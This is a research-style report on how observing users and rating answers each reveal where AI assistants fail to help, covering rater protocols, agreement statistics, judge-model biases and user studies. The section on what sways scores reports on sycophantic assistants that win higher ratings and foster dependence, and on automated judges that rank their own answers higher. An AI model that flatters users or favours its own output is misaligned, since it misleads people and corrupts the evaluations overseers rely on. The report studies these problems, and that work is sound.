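# Observing users and rating answers: two ways to find out where AI assistants fail to help

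## What counts as a helpfulness failure

An AI assistant, such as the widely used ChatGPT from OpenAI or Claude from Anthropic, is a program built on a language model that answers requests in ordinary language and increasingly carries out tasks for people. To find out whether their assistants are helpful, developers mostly have people or other language models score answers or pick the better of two. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, have an older method. They watch people use a system, either in a session the researchers set up or in the place where people normally use it.

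Researchers who observe users and those who rate answers both want to know where an assistant fails to help. Raters score a piece of text, while observers take notes on a person trying to get something done. How much that difference matters depends on what helpfulness is.

### Helpfulness as a relation

In this report, how helpful an answer is depends on who is asking and what they need it for. The same explanation of compound interest can help a pupil the night before an exam and waste an accountant's time.

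Usability research has long used the same kind of definition. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), an international standard, defines usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals in a particular context, and divides it into effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. On this definition usability is an outcome of use and "not an attribute of a product", although a product's attributes can contribute to it. Whether software is usable therefore depends on who uses it, for what and where. The context includes the technical, physical, social, cultural and organisational surroundings, and users include people who rely on a system's output without operating it. If a man asks an assistant about his mother's tablets, she relies on the answer too, and it may fail her even if it satisfies him.

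Conversations complicate this because a person's purpose can change partway through. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a proposal for giving AI systems a structured record of what their users are trying to achieve, recommends linking an immediate request to the wider goals it may serve. It also separates the result a person wants from the method they are trying, and allows for new information to change which goal matters. Someone who asks for help with a resignation letter may realise three messages later that she wants a transfer. A polished letter is then not much use to her, even though it was the right answer to her first message.

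A use of an assistant is a helpfulness failure if the person doesn't get what they needed for what they were trying to do, or ends up worse off than if they had never asked. This holds regardless of the quality of the text.

### Correctness, satisfaction, preference and outcome

Suppose a woman asks an assistant how to renew her passport but does not mention that she flies in nine days. The assistant correctly describes the ordinary renewal by post, including the form, the photograph and the fee. She is pleased with the answer and posts the form that evening, but renewal by post takes six weeks, so she misses her flight.

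Suppose the assistant had instead written two sentences, saying that anyone traveling soon should book an appointment at a passport office and quoting an outdated fee. She would have been annoyed about taking a day off work and paying more than she expected, but she would have caught her flight.

Correctness is whether the answer agrees with the facts, and here the more correct answer was the one that failed her. Satisfaction is how the person feels about the exchange. She liked the answer that led her to miss her flight, and would have liked it just as much if it had given the wrong fee, since she did not know the fee. Preference is a choice between two answers. If she had seen the postal instructions both as a block of text and as a tidy list, she might have been content with either and still have picked the list, even though both are equally correct and she would have missed the flight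 with both. The outcome is what happened to her task after the conversation, and it is the only one of the four that includes the missed flight.

A user's satisfaction also depends on when you ask. She would have given the postal answer full marks that evening, but not at the departure gate.

This counts as a failure under the definition regardless of blame, even though she may have been at fault for leaving out the one fact that mattered. The event is still worth knowing about, and the developer can decide afterwards whether a question from the assistant ("when do you travel?"), a different screen or nothing at all would have prevented it. The definition does need some limits. If she had followed good advice and a strike had closed the passport office, her loss would have had nothing to do with the assistant. A person who asks for next week's lottery numbers and learns that nobody can supply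 them has not suffered a failure of help in any useful sense either, because the request has no good answer.

The gap between preference and outcome matters in practice because developers commonly collect preferences. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) defines the two separately for step-by-step plans. In the study, people solve mathematics and trivia questions using plans that language models wrote. The preferred plan is the one that more people choose when they see two side by side and predict which will help them more. The helpful plan is the one with which people actually get the right answer on the first try and in less time. The usual practice of training on preferences therefore assumes that people are good at predicting what will help them.

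Measuring the second quantity takes some care, since a skilled person may succeed with a bad plan and an unskilled one may fail with a good one. Balepur and colleagues borrow a model from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates people's skill and the difficulty of the items together. In simplified form, the probability that a person answers correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

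where θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when attempted with that particular plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. A companion equation does the same for the time that successful people took. Since both plans belong to the same question, any difference in β between them comes from the plans, and the plan with the lower β is the more helpful one.

This works because the researchers know that everyone has the same purpose, which is to answer a given question quickly. Ordinary users do not come with a goal written down by somebody else and an answer key. Even in mathematics, a user may want something other than the result. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants in which language models play the users, separates getting the task right from helping in the way the user asked. A check of the final answer would pass a program that runs or a worked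 answer that is correct, even if the assistant wrongly explained the one step the user wanted to understand. It would also pass a full solution given to a user who had asked for a hint, although that user has lost the chance to find the solution themselves.

### How developers define helpfulness

Anthropic trains Claude with the help of a document on the values and behaviour it intends the model to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" and names five things for the model to attend to. Immediate desires are what the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who wants "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. Final goals are the motives behind the request, so a model fixing one bug should point out others it notices,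 because the person presumably wants the whole program to work. Background desiderata are standards the person might never think to state, such as staying in the programming language they already use. Autonomy means that the person decides matters within their own purview, even when the model disagrees. Wellbeing means giving weight to how the person fares in the long run as well as to what they want now.

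Two of the five, background desiderata and long-term wellbeing, would be difficult to find in any transcript, the written record of what the user typed and the assistant answered. Background desiderata are by definition things the user does not type, and effects on long-term wellbeing mostly show after the conversation has ended. Askell and colleagues apply the wellbeing criterion to reliance, which they accept where the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case providing it is fine. If the same person has said they want to get better at programming, handing over the code could be a failure, even though the text would be identical.

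OpenAI's rulebook for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), covers similar ground. In the October 2025 version, the assistant should look past the literal wording of an instruction to the intent behind it, and consider the "plausible implicit goals and preferences" of the people involved. It should also think about how to help users with their long-term goals. It may politely push back when a request runs against their best interests, but should respect their final decision. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the main changes in a revision of 18 August 2026, which concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what the assistant can do. The notes do not mention the passage on intent.

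In one example from the 2025 version, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. OpenAI marks a plain "no" as a violation because the user might be a parent with a child listening. The answer is correct, but whether it helps depends on who else hears it.

Both companies also limit how far the guessing should go. Askell and colleagues warn against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and advise asking when a request is truly ambiguous. OpenAI lets the assistant give advice about a difficult colleague but forbids it to message the colleague on its own. The definition of failure needs a limit too. "What they needed" has to mean what the person needed for their own purposes, including ones they would recognise if they thought about it. Otherwise anyone who disapproves of a user's choices could report a helpfulness failure whenever the assistant went along with those choices.

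The documents describe intentions, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet match them. OpenAI also concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use". Under the *Model Spec*, the assistant should assume the goals of an average, reasonable person when the user's purpose is unknown. This default is sensible, but it will go wrong most often for people whose circumstances are not average.

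Anthropic's document is slightly inconsistent on this point. Askell and colleagues reject technology that serves people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment, but then hope that people will leave a conversation "feeling better off". The woman with the passport form felt better off. It is clear from the surrounding pages that Askell and colleagues also want her to be better off, but the feeling is far easier to measure.

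### Four witnesses

If a failure depends on how well an answer suits a person and their purpose, whoever reports it needs to know something about all three. Four kinds of source are available, and each covers a different part.

Users know their own purpose and situation, and eventually the outcome, but often lack the knowledge to tell a good answer from a bad one. A rater, who did not ask the question and scores answers by written guidelines, has the transcript and as much time to check it as the job allows. An automated judge is a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a human rater, and it works from the text in its instructions. An observer can see the user's screen, hesitations, the papers on the desk and what the user does next, for as long as the visit lasts.

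An automated judge can be asked to assess only a small part of helpfulness. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reproduces a prompt that gives the judge a question and two answers and asks it to score each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10, avoiding ties if it can. The judge must consider only how well each answer addresses the question and ignore any harm in the content. That is reasonable in a paper that weighs helpfulness against safety, but it is much narrower than what Anthropic and OpenAI mean by helpfulness, and the prompt doesn't include who asked or why. Given the two passport answers, such a judge would very likely favour the one that made the woman miss her flight. A human rater given the same text might well do the same.

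An observer at her kitchen table could have noticed the suitcase. To learn what a user is thinking as well, observers can use the think-aloud method, in which a person says what is on their mind while doing a task or reviewing it afterwards. Field observation means watching people where they live or work, doing their own tasks rather than ones the researcher set. Ethnography is field observation over a much longer period, with interviews and notes, to understand a group's practices in the group's own terms.

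Observers also miss some failures. One who left that evening would have recorded a satisfied user and a completed form. Observation is also slow, it reaches few people, and being watched can change what they do, whereas an automated judge can score thousands of answers. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on which failures each detects and what resources each requires.

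## How raters and automated judges score answers

Rating covers far more answers than observation because developers can divide the work among many people who all do the same standardized task. The chip company NVIDIA has published the data and instructions from one such project. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions compared pairs of answers to about 40,000 prompts.

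### From a prompt to a score

Wang and colleagues took their prompts from two public collections of real conversations with chatbots, sampling so that each topic, difficulty level or language was represented. For each prompt, two models from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer.

The written guidelines required raters to flag and skip any prompt asking for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. A developer relying on this dataset alone would therefore learn nothing about how its model fails in those areas, where people's circumstances matter a great deal.

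For the remaining prompts, raters score each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. They then compare the two answers, giving most weight to helpfulness, then to correctness and clarity. If the answers tie, raters should slightly prefer the shorter one. They may look facts up with a search engine but may not use AI tools. They may assume that the conversation will continue, so an answer that asks a clarifying question, such as "when do you travel?" in the passport example, can win.

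Three to five people independently compare each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that are closest together, drop the pair if even those differ by more than two points, and round the average to a whole number. Suppose five raters give −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3. The three closest scores average −1.67, which rounds to −2, and the +1 and +3 are discarded. The rater who gave +3 may have been careless, or may have known something about the subject that the others didn't.

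A developer could instead have raters score one answer at a time against a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn or lose points. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, compared the two formats. They had a language model write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked 51 practising lawyers to judge them, using rubrics for some tasks and pairwise choices for others. When choosing between two documents, the lawyers picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. When they used rubrics written by other legal experts, that document scored higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, which is not much better than chance. Rubric scoring also took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes against 1.9 for pairwise choices.

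About three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria ended in a tie, so these particular rubrics may have missed whatever the instructions varied. Rubrics also show why an answer lost, unlike a preference alone.

### Measuring agreement

Two raters who tick boxes at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters label the same 100 answers:

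| | Rater B: helpful | Rater B: not helpful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: helpful | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Rater A: not helpful | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 85 of the 100 answers, so p_o = 0.85. By chance, both would choose "helpful" with probability 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 and both would choose "not helpful" with probability 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, so p_e = 0.71. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. The table also shows that at least one rater marked 25 answers "not helpful", but both raters did so for only 10 of them.

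Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be low even when annotators almost always agree, if nearly everything gets the same label. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of when an assistant should apply the user preferences it remembers, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of their answers to one question, but kappa was −0.010. Both gave the same label so often that they would be expected to agree 97.77% of the time by chance. Rare failures produce this pattern, so anyone looking for them should check the table of the annotators' labels as well as the kappa.

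Experts disagree more than one might expect. The physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) agreed on the correctness of answers 80% to 89% of the time, with a mean kappa of 0.61. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on tasks from 44 occupations, professionals comparing pieces of work in their own field agreed 71% of the time. Wang and colleagues report a higher kappa of 0.89, using a version of the measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, but they calculated it after discarding the outlying scores, which was bound to raise it.

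### Putting a model in the rater's place

An automated judge needs a prompt, criteria and a check against human labels. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used a typical prompt in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* The prompt contains a question, two answers, and an instruction to compare the answers on six criteria, including helpfulness and accuracy, while ignoring their order and length. The judge writes a short explanation that ends in a verdict. A thousand verdicts cost between $0.31 and $7.28 with the 2026 models they tested.

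Judges agree more closely with experts when the criteria are broken into small pieces. *RubricsTree* (2026), a method for evaluating health assistants, replaces broad scores with a tree of yes-or-no questions, which raised the judge's agreement with clinical experts from a kappa of 0.431 to 0.787. Purely factual criteria work better still. In *MKA* (2026), a test on professional tasks, raters checked facts such as whether a computed value fell within a tolerance. They agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, and the automated judge agreed with them 96.2% of the time. It is much harder to write such checks for whether a particular reader can use an explanation.

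A developer calibrates a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels that weren't used to build it, and can later use such labels to correct for the judge's errors. The result depends partly on who does the labeling. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared one judge with two groups of physicians on the same 82,500 rubric decisions. The judge scored 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other, where 1 is a perfect match.

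A judge's calibration on one kind of task may also be a poor guide to its performance on another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including the strongest models of April 2026. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, came fifth on a benchmark of human preferences and twentieth on one with objectively correct answers. On the preference benchmark, a judge with "85% agreement" had a kappa of about 0.48, the same as in the table above. Correcting for chance explains only part of that drop, since 85% agreement on labels split evenly between two answers would give a kappa of 0.70. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, and the kappa apparently includes them.

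### What ratings do well

Raters can work blind, comparing two unlabelled answers, whereas someone using an assistant at home usually knows which company made it. The blinding is rarely perfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Raters can also check facts that the user accepts without checking, such as the passport fee. Experts can check much more if they have time. The professionals in GDPval spent an average of over an hour on each comparison.

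Ratings can also be repeated, unlike an observed session in someone's home. Developers keep the prompts and old answers, so they can give a new model the same test and change one thing at a time.

The biggest advantage is probably sensitivity to small differences. Suppose a new version of an assistant really does win 52% of comparisons with the old one. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting this (80% power), with the usual two-sided 5% threshold for significance, needs

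n = [(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)) / (0.52 − 0.50)]² ≈ 4,900

comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, while large differences need few. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, calculate that about 114 are enough to tell 65% from 50%, even with 90% power.

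No observational study supplies 4,900 comparisons. Lawyers working at the median pace in Yang and colleagues' study would need about 157 hours to make that many, while the 2026 automated judges that Lukassen and colleagues priced could make them for $2 to $36. But the formula assumes independent comparisons, so nine verdicts on the same task, as in GDPval, provide less information than nine independent ones. More comparisons also make only the estimate of preference more precise, and they don't measure outcomes.

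### What sways the scores

**Length.** Longer answers tend to win, and it is hard to say how much of this is error. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians and then had the same models rank the answers. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight. But Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict (under 0.011), and Lukassen and colleagues found that judge models from 2026 penalise padding, which the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded. These findings are compatible if long answers win mostly because they contain more information, which padding does not add. The effect also depends on the judge model. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Gemini and Llama judges favoured expanded answers, while Claude leaned slightly against them.

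People also respond to length. Yang and colleagues regenerated some of the weaker documents to reverse which document in the pair was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share holds for the whole study, the lawyers' 66.9% would fall to about 56%, close to the rubrics' result. The usual remedy is length control, which means estimating how verdicts depend on the difference in length and reporting the win rate for answers of equal length. This removes the reward for padding, but in legal work, where being thorough takes words, it probably also removes credit for some real quality.

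Lukassen and colleagues tested the effect of emotional tone and invented citations, though not of confident phrasing as such. They used pairs of correct answers, one clearer than the other. Padding and emotional rewriting lowered the 2026 judges' accuracy on these pairs from 94–98% to 77–84%. Some of that drop may be fair, because an angry or fearful rewrite can also be less clear. Invented citations now count against an answer, even when it is the better one.

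Formatting can change a win rate by several points. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work, particularly its layout, its win rate rose by 5 points, more than twice the difference in the 4,900-comparison example. Layout is part of the job in a slide deck, so the experts had reason to reward it, but the win rate alone does not show whether the content improved. The experts' written justifications showed that GPT-5 had been losing mainly because of formatting errors.

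**Agreement with the user.** In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. The effects were the same size in a live chat and a hypothetical one, so using raters with no stake in the matter may not remove them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective assistant lower on respect than an ordinary or a flattering one. But in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), rated quality rose as answers went from critical to neutral or affirmative, then fell once the agreement became excessive. Rating guidelines can counter the preference for agreement. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, raters should generally prefer an answer that corrects a false premise. This is useful when there is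 a fact to check, but less so when a user wants to hear that they were right in a quarrel.

Automated judges can favor their own answers. A model that ranks itself first may be right, so Ansari and colleagues compared where each judge ranked its own answer with where the other judges ranked the same answer. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own nearly three places higher. This happened even though the models' names were hidden, and revealing them reduced the bias slightly. Without the rubric, the average gap was 1.26 places, so the rubric barely reduced the bias.

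Automated judges can also favour answers from models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of older open models and found that judges favoured their own family's answers by 6.7 percentage points, even though no judge saw its own output. This may be partly because the judges found text from their own family easier to predict. The size of the preference varies, and *Play Favorites* (2025) found none in Llama and Mistral judges.

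The standard remedy is a panel of judges from several families, which dilutes each one's favouritism. It adds less evidence than the number of judges suggests, because models make many of the same mistakes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have managed less than one. Ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth about 3.5, and varying the model family or the style of prompt did not eliminate the shared errors. The choice of members matters as well: in Awuni and colleagues' data it changed 18.5% of outcomes.

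**Order bias**, a judge's preference for an answer because of its position, has shrunk the most. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two answers, two judges from 2024 changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 than they would have if the test had simply been repeated. The 2026 judges changed at most 6 more. Small and cheap models still need checking. Norman and colleagues found two judges that were almost perfectly consistent when the test was repeated but still clearly favoured one position. Asking in both orders and averaging the verdicts cancels this preference, but it doubles the cost and turns every reversed verdict into a tie.

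**Raters who use AI.** A rater may also ask an AI assistant to choose the better answer. We can't easily tell how often this happens, because a click on "Response 1 is better" looks the same whether the rater or the assistant chose it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied a milder case, in which people checked labels that an AI had already supplied. Participants corrected fewer errors when they had to enter the correction themselves, and those with a favourable view of AI let more errors through.

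Developers can ban AI tools, as NVIDIA did, and vet their raters, though vetting is expensive if it comes late. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), the researchers discarded the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers, mostly for inattention and poor quality, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $41 to $93. An older defence is to combine several people's answers. Research reviewed in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) found that pooled judgments from non-experts can match those of experts. Pooling works because careless people make different mistakes, so it helps less when raters all consult the same assistant and tend to make the same mistakes.

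## What the user knows and the rater does not

The passport example suggests a general argument against relying on ratings alone:

1. Whether an answer helps depends on the person's purpose, their situation and what they later do with the answer.
2. A rater or an automated judge sees only the transcript.
3. The transcript does not contain enough of that information.
4. So nobody can recover some failures from the transcript.

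The conclusion follows if two people can have the same conversation with different results. Suppose ten people ask the passport question in the same words and get the same postal instructions, but one of them flies in nine days. A judge that reads only the text must give all ten the same verdict. Its best choice is "helpful", which is right for nine people but misses the only failure. In general, if an answer fails a share p of the people who have a given conversation, no judge of the text can have an error rate on that conversation below the smaller of p and 1 − p.

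A good rater could still see from the text that failing to ask about travel dates was a risk. But the rater couldn't tell which of the ten missed a flight, or whether the answer fails one person in ten or one in a thousand. A developer deciding what to fix first would want to know that. How often this happens in real conversations is an empirical question.

### How many requests depend on the person

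Many requests, such as a question about the capital of France, have the same good answer for nearly everyone, but for others the answer depends on who is asking. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used three language models to label whether each of 3,580 queries, drawn from five datasets used to test such models, needed more context. All three models marked 1,881 of the queries (53%) as needing it. One example is "Is coffee good for you?", because the answer may differ for someone with high blood pressure.

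That figure is based only on the models' judgments, though people who checked a sample considered about three quarters of the models' follow-up questions important. The first premise therefore seems to hold for roughly half of these queries. Even for a closed question, the right answer can depend on who is listening, as in OpenAI's tooth fairy example.

### The rated answer may not be the one the user got

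The second premise describes the usual practice, but raters often have even less than the user's transcript. For instance, NVIDIA's raters scored new answers that the people who wrote the prompts had never received.

Using the same model doesn't fully solve this, because assistants now adapt to what they remember about a user. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and copy back the answers. They also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same two models through the programming interface, which has no memory of any user. Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations. When the question was about companies, the answers from the programming interface included Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in people's own accounts.

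The other four prompts were benchmark questions, two on medicine and two on ethics. On one of the medical questions, users' accounts produced all four possible answers. But Wang and colleagues chose these questions because the models already gave inconsistent answers to them, so they don't show how often personalisation changes a factual answer. The researchers got a better idea from a larger test with simulated users, in which they put somebody's past conversation in front of each of 514 exam-style questions. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini then gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten ordinary runs.

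Some of the difference between the accounts and the programming interface may come from standing instructions that the chat app gives the model, rather than from memory. More varied recommendations may also be better. Both models are now old. Still, a developer who has raters score answers from a model without memory is partly testing answers that its users don't get.

### Comparing users with third parties

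The third premise is the hardest to test. Researchers can easily show that outsiders and users give different ratings, but the outsiders may have carelessly missed information that was in the transcript.

An experiment on web search largely avoids this problem. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, asked paid assessors to pick queries from their own Google history that they had typed for personal reasons. This produced 23,530 queries. The researchers then showed a query with two sets of ten results to its owner and to five other assessors, without telling anyone whose query it was. The same people were owners of some queries and strangers to others, so a difference in skill or effort between two groups can't explain the result.

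In five experiments the researchers deliberately made one set of results worse, so they knew which set was better without relying on the owner's opinion. Owners preferred the better set more often than strangers did in all five, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. The table shows how many assessors of each kind would be needed to establish that one set was better.

| How the worse set differed | Owners needed | Strangers needed | Saving |
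|---|---|---|---|
| Google's results 42–50 in place of 12–20 | 19 | 24 | 21% |
| Two high results swapped with two low ones | 191 | 322 | 41% |
| Results 11 and 12 inserted near the top | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| Result 21 inserted in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% |
| Results for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 | 44% |

The savings of 41% and 44% may be too high, because in those experiments the better set was Google's normal top ten, which the owners might have remembered from their original search. When neither set was the normal top ten, the savings were 21% and 11%. Knowing why you searched for something helps you judge the results, but strangers can still judge them fairly well.

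A sixth experiment tested a real change Google was considering. Strangers disliked it, while owners were about neutral, which was closer to what Google saw in its live traffic. Chouldechova and Mease could not disclose the details, so the result is suggestive at most.

Users and raters have more to disagree about in conversations than in lists of links. In Chu, Ai and colleagues' *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), 51 people brought their own questions to a search assistant over 45 days. Behind the assistant was one of 25 people looking things up. Users rated their satisfaction from 0 to 4 after each dialogue. Nine annotators, in groups of three, later read dialogues and tried to rate them as the user would have.

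The annotators barely agreed with each other at first. Chu and colleagues had them reconsider, look at each other's ratings and then discuss the remaining disagreements, until their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) reached 0.96. Their agreement with the users hardly improved, rising from 33% of dialogues to at most 38%, or from 62% to at most 66% if the top two grades count as one. A developer who looked only at the kappa would have overestimated the quality of these labels.

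The researchers then examined 33 dialogues in which the user's rating and the annotators' differed by at least two points. The user gave the lower rating in 29 of them. Eight of these users thought the answers were too short to be useful, and three thought they were too long. Two complained that the answers missed the point, two that they were one-sided, and two that they came too slowly. One user each complained about an aggressive tone, outdated information, poor organisation and the lack of a clarifying question. The other eight gave no reason.

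Most of these complaints concern things visible in the text. An annotator can see how long an answer is but doesn't know how much the user wanted to read. A careful annotator could have checked whether information was outdated. Only the slowness of replies was certainly not visible in the text. So the study supports the third premise, but some of the disagreement was probably the annotators' fault. The mix of complaints would also be different today, since language models rarely answer too slowly or too briefly.

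Microsoft's experience with its search engine Bing is the best evidence against the premise. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company collected labels from people who had just done a search and knew what they were looking for. It then chose the model and prompt whose judgments best matched those labels. The resulting GPT-4 judge was 28% more accurate than typical crowdworkers and cost a twentieth as much. Microsoft's own staff were 24% more accurate than the crowdworkers. Evidently a query and a web page contain a lot of information about what the searcher wanted, and human raters were not using all of it.

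But Microsoft could find this judge only because it had the searchers' own labels. The accuracy figures are also relative, so they don't show how many searchers' preferences the judge still got wrong. On an older public collection, Thomas and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of the people who had written the search topics. By one common measure, the two sets of labels produced nearly the same ranking of the best research groups (0.97, where 1 is identical) but quite different lists of the hardest queries (0.40). Part of that contrast arises because there were 250 queries to rank and only 14 groups, and the contrast was much smaller by another measure. Still, a judge that is good at picking the best system can be much worse at finding the requests on which systems fail.

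In *Ouvia* (2026), a study of speech translation, people who rated recordings of other people's conversations also gave the same usability scores, on average, as the people who had taken part. But equal averages don't show that both groups gave low scores to the same conversations, which raters would have to do to find the failures that users experienced.

### Replications with language models

The closest modern test comes from Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*. They built a tool that writes literature reviews tailored to a researcher's interests, which it infers from papers the researcher selects. The tool did well in automated tests with simulated users. The team then watched 21 computer scientists think aloud as each used it for 90 minutes on their own questions.

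Participants were satisfied with 73% of the tool's output. Their complaints about the rest included nine common kinds of error that the automated tests had missed. For example, the tool would present something true of one paper as true of a researcher's work in general, or propose a search so specific that it would leave out useful material.

That could mean the researchers had been measuring the wrong things. So they gave four judge models a definition of each error, six examples, and the same papers and other material that the user had seen, and asked whether the user had been satisfied. Always answering "satisfied" would have been right 67% of the time, and none of the judges did significantly better. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt or a specially trained model might succeed. But the judges' failure is stronger evidence for the third premise than a simple disagreement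 between users and raters, because the judges had been given the error definitions and the documents.

A second replication is harder to interpret. In *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers*, Garg, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot called Carebot for 18- to 25-year-olds who look after someone with an illness. When a judge model chose between an answer from Carebot and one from the original model, it chose Carebot's 85% of the time, excluding pairs where it favored neither. Ninety young carers then used one version or the other. Those who used Carebot were more likely to find it brief and overly practical, with too little emotional support.

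However, the judge, GLM 5.2, had also written the conversations that Garg and colleagues used to train Carebot, so it may have favored its own style. A rater can also see from a transcript that replies are short. The study shows that a judge's preference can be a poor guide to how users react, but not that the text lacked the information the judge needed.

Some of what users experience may be hard for anyone else to recognize. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotion labels people gave their own posts with the labels outsiders gave them, and found kappas between 0 and 0.45. On most emotions, language models matched the writers' labels better than human outsiders did. As at Bing, a model can judge more accurately than human outsiders and still fall far short of what the writer knows.

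### Asking students about their own conversations

In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) tried collecting what the user knew along with the transcript. Their browser extension adds a short form to ChatGPT. The user describes the conversation, what it was for and how it went, rates their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and links to the transcript.

Twenty-six students at a university in the northeastern United States used it for two weeks. They submitted 206 reports, and the researchers could still open the transcripts for 194 of them, from 25 students. The average rating was 4.19, and four in five conversations got a 4 or a 5. Two researchers read each student's note and stated purpose, then the transcript, and recorded a failure if the note or the rating indicated that the student had not got what they wanted. They recorded failures in 45 conversations, or 23%.

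| Type of failure | Conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant misunderstood the request | 15 | 2.80 |
| Student dissatisfied, cause unclear | 11 | 3.18 |
| Repeated attempts without a usable result | 10 | 2.60 |
| Factual error or invention | 7 | 3.57 |
| Refusal or missing capability | 1 | 4.00 |
| Missing or inadequate sources | 1 | 4.00 |
| No failure | 149 | 4.54 |

The notes include details that a rater would struggle to guess. One student gave up on a coding problem because it had become "too much work to continue troubleshooting". The transcript would end much as it would have if the student had got the code working. Another student gave 4 out of 5 to a conversation with 16 follow-up messages, but noted that about 10% of what the assistant said was inaccurate.

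Ojewale and colleagues conclude that most of the failures can be recognized only by reading the transcript alongside the user's note. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They never recorded a failure from the transcript alone, so every failure in their data depends on a note or a rating by design. Testing the claim would mean giving the same 194 transcripts to raters without the notes and counting how many of the 45 failures they found. They would probably find some, since a student who has to restate a request leaves evidence in the transcript, and an expert might catch more than seven factual errors.

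The students also chose which conversations to report, so the 23% is a share of the conversations they thought worth reflecting on. The share for all their conversations could be higher or lower.

### Can developers recover the missing information?

Malaviya and colleagues gave raters more context. They wrote follow-up questions for each query and supplied one set of answers, such as the user's budget or level of expertise. With this context, automated judges agreed with each other 3 to 10 percentage points more often, and people 3 to 5 points more often. In some comparisons between models, a different model won. Raters also gave style as their reason less often.

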